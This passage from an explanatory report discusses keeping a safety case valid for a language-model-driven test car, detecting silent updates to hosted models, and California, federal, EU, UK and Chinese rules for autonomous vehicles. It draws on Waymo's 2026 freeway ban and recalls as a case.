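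Evidence about the car can also become outdated when its controller changes. With an earlier controller, the Corolla needed about 22.5 metres to reach its tightest left turn but only 12 to reach its tightest right turn. The experimenters did not repeat the measurement with the final controller. Most attempts ended at the first turn, which was to the left, so slow left steering may have made some of the models' errors there harder to correct.

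A fix also needs its own test. The experimenters first tried to fix the speed overshoot by resetting openpilot's speed controller whenever the car stopped. The reset made no difference, because the acceleration was building up in a different, Toyota-specific part of the software.

| Change | What it could affect | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Perception, decisions, delay, refusals | Recorded scenes, then the full closed-course test |
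| New prompt or tool output | Willingness to drive, caution, choice of speed | The same |
| Application update | Hidden instructions, delay, how a person interrupts the model | Delay and interruption tests, recorded scenes, then a sample of course runs |
| New controller software | Speed, turning circle, braking | Measurements of the car, then the full closed-course test |
| New network or server location | The slowest delays | Delay and disconnection tests |

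Interruption is on the list because pressing stop in Cursor and then typing could overwrite the previous message. The operator therefore ended Grok's attempts by sending a new message instead. An update that changed this behaviour could break an operator's stop procedure.

For the closed lot, the company can repeat sixty course runs after a change. A safety case that relied on 275 million miles of driving would be much harder to keep valid, because nobody could repeat those miles after every update. It is therefore better to base the case on tests the company can repeat and on a separate stopping system that does not change with the model.

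### Freezing a version and detecting silent updates

With a downloadable model, a developer can keep the weights unchanged and have the car check a digital fingerprint of the files before each start. Any further training produces a different model. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* cites earlier research in which extra training on seemingly harmless data had unintended effects, so a developer who trains the model further on pictures of the lot also has to retest its other behaviour.

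A frozen model keeps its known weaknesses until the developer approves a new version. It also cannot learn about changes in its surroundings, such as a new kind of barrier. But a developer can study a known weakness and limit its effects, which is harder when the weaknesses may change overnight. This is a good reason to prefer a frozen model for a vehicle.

Some vendors of hosted models sell dated versions that they promise not to change. This is better than using a name that always points to the newest model, but the vendor can still retire the version, and new server hardware may change how quickly it responds. The contract should require the vendor to give notice of both, and enough time to test a replacement.

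The developer can also check for unannounced changes by sending the model the same recorded scenes every morning. Because the model's answers vary, the check has to compare how often it gives dangerous commands. Suppose the tested version gives one 1 per cent of the time, and an update raises this to 5 per cent. If the developer sends 100 scenes and stops the car after four or more dangerous commands, the check will catch the change about three times in four. It will also raise a false alarm about once every 54 days. An update made later in the day would go unchecked until the next morning, so the developer still needs the contract.

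### UN Regulation 156

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), which applies in many countries, requires carmakers to run a software update management system, a set of procedures for recording versions, assessing the effect of each update and delivering it safely. According to the software company itemis, this covers updates made in a workshop as well as those sent over the air.

The main tool is an identification number for software relevant to a vehicle's type approval, the official certificate that a vehicle model meets the rules. Steering software, for instance, can have its own number, and UL notes that an inspector can read it from the vehicle. The manufacturer must know which software versions the number covers and assess whether each update affects the approval. SecureWorld reports that if an update adds or alters a function, the manufacturer must verify, validate and record it before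 release.

Amendments to the regulation became binding on 4 June 2026, according to a United Nations notice (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* summarises an interpretation that an update to a registered vehicle now requires a number for every approval the manufacturer assesses during the update, unless the manufacturer plans no software updates for that system.

A hosted model fits this arrangement badly. The vendor can replace the model on its servers without changing any file in the car or the number an inspector reads. The carmaker could include the model's version in its own records only if the vendor disclosed every change. The carmaker also has to be able to restore the previous software when an update fails, which is impossible once the vendor has withdrawn the old model. To satisfy the purpose of the regulation, the carmaker would have to treat each change on the vendor's servers as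 an update to the car.

### When a safety case becomes paperwork

In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, even though the aircraft had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the people who wrote the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for some 30 years, and that the work had become a paperwork exercise. People who watch a video of a car finishing a cone course could make the same assumption on much less evidence.

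Nancy Leveson, the engineer behind System-Theoretic Process Analysis, made a more general criticism in 2011. She argued that people who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and that they should try to show that it is unsafe instead. Yu and colleagues' procedure is open to this objection because it searches the system's documents for evidence to support each lowest-level claim but has no step that searches for evidence against it. Yu and colleagues expect the finished structure to reveal safety gaps, which it can do if the people building it are willing to leave branches empty.

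Defenders of safety cases usually answer that someone independent should assess them, and both ISO 26262 and UL 4600 provide for this. Independence alone is not enough, since the Nimrod's safety case had an independent adviser, which Haddon-Cave also criticised. An assessor needs the raw recordings, time to run new tests and the authority to delay a release. An assessor can buy access to a hosted model and test it without the developer's help, which is rarely possible with a robotaxi company's software.

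Recording doubts in the safety case gives the assessor a place to start. For the closed lot, the list would include the unmeasured left turn, the speed overshoot and the employee who walks in to free a stuck car. Each doubt needs a date and a named person responsible for resolving it. If the case for a language model driving a vehicle lists no open doubts, the assessor should check whether anyone looked for them, and who.

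The strongest reply is to keep testing the case after the car enters service. UL 4600 does this with safety performance indicators, which measure whether a particular claim still holds. In the lot, the company assumed one emergency stop every 202 metres, or about 35 a week. If it records 60 in a week, chance is a very unlikely explanation, and something in the model, the car or the lot has probably changed. Even if every stop worked and nobody was hurt, the calculation behind the top claim no longer holds, and the car should stay parked until the company knows why the stops increased.

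## Meeting regulators' conditions for public roads

A company that tests a vehicle on a fenced private lot may be the only reader of its own safety case, but a government may also want to see it if the vehicle drives on public streets. Countries differ on what a developer must show, who reviews it, and whether the review comes before or after the vehicle drives. California is a good place to follow one application from start to finish because it publishes unusually detailed rules and overhauled them in April 2026.

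### Whether a supervised car counts as autonomous

Suppose a team wants to drive a converted Corolla through a Californian city with GPT-6 Astra in control and a safety driver at the brake. The team could argue that it needs no permit, because the comma four is a driver-assistance device and a person supervises it throughout. An earlier version of the state's testing rule, published by the Department of Motor Vehicles (California DMV, 2020), excluded driver-assistance systems that cannot drive without a person's constant control or active monitoring.

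That argument is weak under the current rule. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* covers vehicles that are capable of operating at SAE Levels 3 to 5 or "designed with the goal" of doing so. A model that needs stopping every 202 metres is not capable of this, but a team that tells the model to finish a route unaided seems to have that goal. Under the rule, having a person monitor the car and be able to take over does not change whether it is an autonomous test vehicle. The DMV may rely on demonstrations and media reports when it decides, so a video that a team posts of ChatGPT driving a car may be evidence that the rule applies.

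The team could reply that it designed the system for permanent supervision, as Comma did with openpilot. That is believable for software that only holds a lane, but much less so for a model that chooses the direction at every turn. The wording is open to dispute, so it would be sensible to ask the DMV before the first drive.

The vehicle's category therefore depends on more than the aftermarket device. A car fitted with a comma four can be Level 2 when the device runs its own software, and an autonomous test vehicle when the device carries out the commands of a model meant to drive alone.

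California's definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who modifies a vehicle by installing autonomous technology. On the natural reading, the team is the manufacturer here. Toyota built an ordinary car and OpenAI installed nothing, so neither would have to apply for the permit or answer to the DMV for the testing.

The rule defines a driver as the person in physical control when the car is not in autonomous mode, so while Astra steers, the car has a test driver but no driver. The model does not count as the driver, and it is not a remote driver either, because the rule requires a remote driver to be a natural person. The test driver must obey traffic law in both modes. If the car runs a red light under the model's control, the police can also send a notice of noncompliance to the team, which counts as the manufacturer.

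Moving the trial to a car park may not avoid the permit. California's definition of a public road includes off-street public parking, which under state law covers publicly owned car parks and free ones that shops keep open for customers. Repeating DrivingBench in a supermarket car park could therefore require the same permit as driving on a street, even if the car park were empty.

### One application, step by step

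According to a California State Assembly analysis, 36 companies have permits to test with a driver, down from a high of 58. The table shows how the team would go through the same process, starting with only a trial like DrivingBench.

| Step | What California requires | What the team would have |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Closed testing | Tests in conditions as close as practicable to the intended streets, and a reasonable finding that the car is safe there | Runs round cones in an empty lot |
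| 2. Financial cover | $5 million for injury, death and property damage | Nothing, until an insurer agrees |
| 3. Test drivers | A licence held for three years, at most one violation point, no at-fault injury crash, no drink-driving conviction in ten years, and a training course | People who might qualify, but no course |
| 4. Safety case | A description with evidence on functional safety, safety of the intended function, AI safety, cybersecurity and operational safety | Recordings, code and a list of known faults |
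| 5. Vehicle details | Identification number, number plate and the version of the driving software, signed under penalty of perjury | A model version that the vendor controls |
| 6. Application | A form and $3,600, which covers ten cars and 20 test drivers | The money |

The first and fourth steps are the hard ones. DrivingBench's course did not simulate any street that the team could name. The team would have to build a course that does, with traffic lights, pedestrians and other cars, and then explain why it considers a model with a five-second delay safe there. It could not honestly make that case at 50 km/h. It might be able to at walking pace, but a car moving that slowly on a city street is a hazard to the traffic behind it.

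For driverless testing and commercial use, the DMV requires the description of the safety case to cover the operational design domain, remote operations, misuse and dealings with first responders. The description can leave these out for testing with a safety driver.

The DMV then has ten business days to tell the team whether the application is complete. The rule sets no deadline for reviewing the application's substance, and the DMV may consult outside experts during that review. The DMV must give the team a reasonable chance to correct any deficiency before it refuses the application. A permit lasts two years and lets the team carry passengers but not charge them.

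The permit also comes with continuing duties. Each car needs a separate recorder that stores at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before a collision in a form nobody can alter. The team must keep the data for three years. Thirty seconds covers hundreds of planning cycles for a conventional system but about three camera frames for Astra. The DMV can also ask for the steering and braking commands, but the rule does not mention a model's prompt, conversation or stated reasons. A team that wants to understand a crash should record those too.

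Every month the team must also report each time the test driver took over because of a system failure, even if a simulation shows the car would have been fine. The rule calls such a failure a "malfunction" that prevents the system from driving reliably, and it may be unclear whether that includes a language model's misinterpretations. No part had broken when GPT-5.6 Sol drove over a line of cones because it treated their colours as meaningful. The definition extends to any situation in which the system's driving is degraded, so the DMV would probably expect a report, but a team that wanted a short list could try to argue that such an error is not a malfunction.

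### From a test permit to a paid service

According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), developers must complete testing with a safety driver, then driverless testing, before commercial deployment. Each test stage requires 50,000 miles for ordinary cars and 500,000 for heavy lorries.

At DrivingBench's rates, the first 50,000 miles would take Astra about six years of continuous driving, cost $4.6 million in model fees and require about 400,000 interventions. No rule sets a maximum number of interventions, but the team has to submit the failures with its application for a driverless permit. The DMV can refuse the permit if it finds an unreasonable risk.

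A good system can easily complete 50,000 miles, but doing so proves little about injuries. A driverless car that injured someone every 50,000 miles on average, about 27 times the human rate, would have a 37 per cent chance of finishing this stage without injuring anybody. The mileage mainly gives the developer time to encounter the conditions on the intended roads, and the judgement about safety has to come from the safety case.

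A driverless test also needs a monitored communication link with a redundant network, a plan for losing that link, and staff who answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. If officials close off an area, the company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it. The applicant must certify that the system is Level 4 or 5. OpenAI makes no such claim for Astra, so the team would be making that certification for a model it did not build and cannot inspect.

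California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* also requires the manufacturer to certify that its vehicles are designed to be incapable of driving autonomously outside their stated operational design domain. A general-purpose model will attempt to drive on almost any road that appears in its images, so other software in the car would have to enforce the limits. This is feasible for a boundary on a map but much harder for a condition such as heavy rain, because the car must first detect it.

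A company that wants to run a robotaxi service also needs approval from the state's utilities regulator. The new DMV rules leave that regulator's separate requirements unchanged, according to Inside Global Tech. In August 2026 the California Public Utilities Commission (2026) approved Waymo's updated passenger safety plan, which the company needed for a larger service area and a new vehicle. Three months later, the DMV reduced the area where Waymo was allowed to operate.

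### The freeway restriction of November 2026

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars on Interstate 280 while they ran a traffic break, holding back the traffic behind them. According to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, an officer swerved in front of the Waymo to force it to slow down. Waymo said the Route 101 incident caused no injuries or collisions.

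The California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November and announced the decision six days later. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the restriction applies to both the deployment permit and the driverless-testing permit. Waymo can still test on freeways with a trained person behind the wheel, and its cars still carry passengers on ordinary streets. Waymo also suspended freeway rides in its other markets, where the DMV has no authority.

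The legal ground was an "imminent hazard", which California defines as an operating condition with a substantial likelihood of severe injury if the cars keep running until the state can finish an investigation. Under the testing rule, the DMV normally gives 15 days' notice before it suspends a permit, but it must act at once on an imminent hazard. The definition concerns what could happen next, so it does not require a crash. Workers on foot in a closed lane have no protection from a car that does not recognise the closure.

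The DMV also had to consider that an earlier fix had not worked. In June, Waymo had recalled thousands of cars after some drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). The recall report listed more than a dozen such incursions. Waymo updated the software, and at the end of July its cars were about to return to Bay Area freeways (Barmann, 2026, *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*). The three cars entered the closure on Route 101 about three months later.

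Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that Waymo must prove its cars can safely handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions before they can return to freeways. The DMV has given no timetable.

Waymo announced two federal recalls on 20 November, one for closed freeway lanes and the other for manually directed traffic, where its cars failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026)). *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives the number of vehicles as 4,488, the whole driverless fleet. Waymo had already sent out an update for the hand-signal problem but was still developing one for closed lanes, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls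 covering its robotaxis*.

All this happened to Waymo even though its cars have 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers. These failures may not show up in that figure, because Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways and a count of crashes doesn't include a car that drives into a closure and hits nobody. Closures are also rare enough per mile that failing at many of them would hardly change an average. Three cars entered the same closure, as one would expect of a fleet that shares its software.

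Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", and that defense has some merit, since human drivers also stray into work zones and states don't bar all of them from the freeway as a result. But a state can fine or disqualify careless human drivers one at a time. When every car shares a weakness, the state's only comparable remedy is to restrict the fleet.

Waymo's cars made these mistakes even though their system already includes a vision-language model for unusual scenes. Supporters of language models expect general knowledge to help in scenes like a traffic break, and a model trained on text about highway policing may well recognise one. But a developer would also have to show that this knowledge changes the car's steering and braking in time. A model like Astra might receive no new image of the road for ten seconds, and in that time an officer could begin a traffic break and be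 directly in front of the car.

### Federal law in the United States

The federal government does not approve cars before sale. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and NHTSA then tests samples, investigates defects and can order recalls. The standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags, but don't include a test of whether a driving system can handle a junction. A Corolla that keeps its steering wheel, pedals and working safety equipment therefore needs no federal permission to be fitted with a language model, though states may have their own requirements.

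A vehicle without a steering wheel or pedals may need an exemption from some standards. Under the usual route, the manufacturer has to show NHTSA that the vehicle is about as safe as a compliant one or that another statutory ground applies. It can then sell up to 2,500 exempt vehicles a year. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in early 2026, proposed a far higher limit and a federal requirement for a safety case. The safety case requirement would matter more to a language-model developer than the exemptions because it would apply to how the car drives.

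NHTSA's Standing General Order requires the companies it names to report crashes involving automated driving systems or Level 2 systems. A new team might not be named. California requires its permit holders to send it the same reports even if the order doesn't name them, and that requirement would remain if NHTSA withdrew the order.

NHTSA can also act against aftermarket equipment. In 2016 it demanded that Comma provide safety information about an earlier device, and the company's founder cancelled the product instead of answering. The agency opened its 2026 investigation into Comma only after two fatal crashes, which is typical of a system that relies on evidence from road use.

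In July 2026 the US Department of Transportation urged developers to fix driverless vehicles that get in the way of police, fire engines and ambulances. Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders* quotes its warning that a vehicle that "cannot safely interact with first responders is a danger to the general public". The department set no driving test, but its demand shows that regulators treat dealing safely with first responders as a basic ability. The incident on Interstate 280 came four months later. A team using a language model would need to stage tests with sirens, blocked lanes and hand signals, including hand signals that contradict a green light.

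### Type approval and other national schemes

Most large car markets outside the United States require an official to approve a vehicle type before anyone can sell it. The table compares their rules with the American ones.

| Place | What the developer must show | To whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, test with a safety driver | Closed testing, financial cover, qualified drivers, a safety case | DMV | Before testing |
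| California, driverless taxi service | 50,000 miles at each test stage, a safety case, enforced operating limits, passenger safety | DMV and Public Utilities Commission | Before service, with reports afterwards |
| United States, federal | Compliance with equipment standards | Nobody in advance | After sale, through crash reports, investigations and recalls |
| European Union | An audited safety management system, scenario tests, a plan for monitoring in service | A national approval authority | Before sale, with reports afterwards |
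| Great Britain | Safety at least equal to careful and competent human drivers | The transport secretary | Before use as a self-driving car, with monitoring afterwards |
| China | Closed-course tests for a trial; a product permit for sale | Local authorities for trials, national ministries for products | Before each |

The United Nations has drafted common rules for automated driving systems, based on a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, physical tests and monitoring in service. A UN working party approved the drafts in January 2026 and sent them to the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations for a vote in June. One version is for countries with type approval, and the other suits self-certifying countries such as the US. Even with a vote in June, the type-approval version could not take effect before about the start of 2027, because member countries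 have six months to object.

The EU has had rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. As adopted, they allowed approval only in small series, which for cars means at most 1,500 of each type per year. They cover uses such as shuttles in a defined area, journeys between fixed hubs and automated parking. Individual member states grant permission for trials, so the team with the Corolla would apply to a national authority.

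Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is the clearest about the standard of driving. It requires the government to publish safety principles, framed so that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This standard is higher than Waymo's benchmark, an average of all human drivers. A company must take legal responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives, and the person in the driving seat is immune from most offences arising from the driving. The government has aimed to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

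Under the Act, a car does not count as driving itself while someone monitors it so that they can intervene immediately, so the team's supervised trial would fall outside the authorisation scheme. It could go ahead under ordinary British traffic law and a government code of practice for trials, with the driver remaining responsible. In California, by contrast, the project's aim can bring the same Corolla under the permit system even with a supervising driver.

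China regulates trials and sales separately. Under national rules from 2021, a company must be registered in the country, pass closed-course tests and provide a trained safety driver before local authorities allow a test vehicle onto chosen roads. To sell Level 3 cars, carmakers also need a product permit. The industry ministry granted the first two in December 2025, each limited to certain roads and speeds. A model hosted abroad would also have to comply with restrictions on sending road images and location data out of the country, and these restrictions alone could rule out the DrivingBench design.

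### Approval or self-certification

The argument for requiring approval is that a system's dangers should be found before the public is exposed to them. A reviewer who asks about construction zones before release may find a weakness without putting the workers there at risk. Approval also gives the regulator a permit it can restrict later. The DMV restricted Waymo's permits six days after the Route 101 incident, and it can refuse to lift the restriction until it has seen proof.

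Supporters of self-certification point out that developers understand their systems far better than officials do, and that an approval can be out of date after the next software update. California reviewed Waymo before its cars used the freeways, but the review did not prevent the incursions. Delay also means more injuries if the new system is safer than human drivers. Many of the injury crashes that Waymo's cars avoided would have happened if a regulator had held the cars back.

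That last argument is strong for Waymo but fails for a general-purpose model, because there is no evidence that such a model would prevent any crashes. Self-certification also requires a standard to certify against. A manufacturer can test whether brakes stop a car within a set distance, and NHTSA can repeat the test. There is no federal standard for recognising a closed lane, so a company's self-certification does not cover that ability. Until such a standard exists, review before release is the better choice for these models, provided the regulator keeps the power to intervene later.

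### What the rules leave out for general-purpose models

California now requires applicants' safety cases to include evidence of "artificial intelligence safety", but its testing rule does not define the term. The rule refers applicants to relevant standards and best practices, most of which assume that the developer controls the model and knows its training data.

The rule requires the developer of a driverless car to state the average and maximum delay between the vehicle and its remote human assistants, who only advise it. It does not require the same figures for a remote model that steers the vehicle, presumably because nobody expected such a model. The DMV could still ask for them in its review.

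These schemes barely cover the company that supplies the model. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models, including technical documentation, but does not require them to test the models' driving. Cars under EU type approval are also largely exempt from the Act's direct requirements for high-risk systems. A supplier could therefore meet its duties under the Act without telling a carmaker anything about how the model behaves at a junction.

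The most practical gap concerns changes to the model. A company with a driverless test permit in California needs fresh approval to drive in a new area, on a new type of road, at different hours, in a different make of car or at a maximum speed more than 15 miles per hour higher. The list does not include new versions of the driving software. If the vendor replaced Astra, the permit could therefore remain valid even though nobody had tested the new model.
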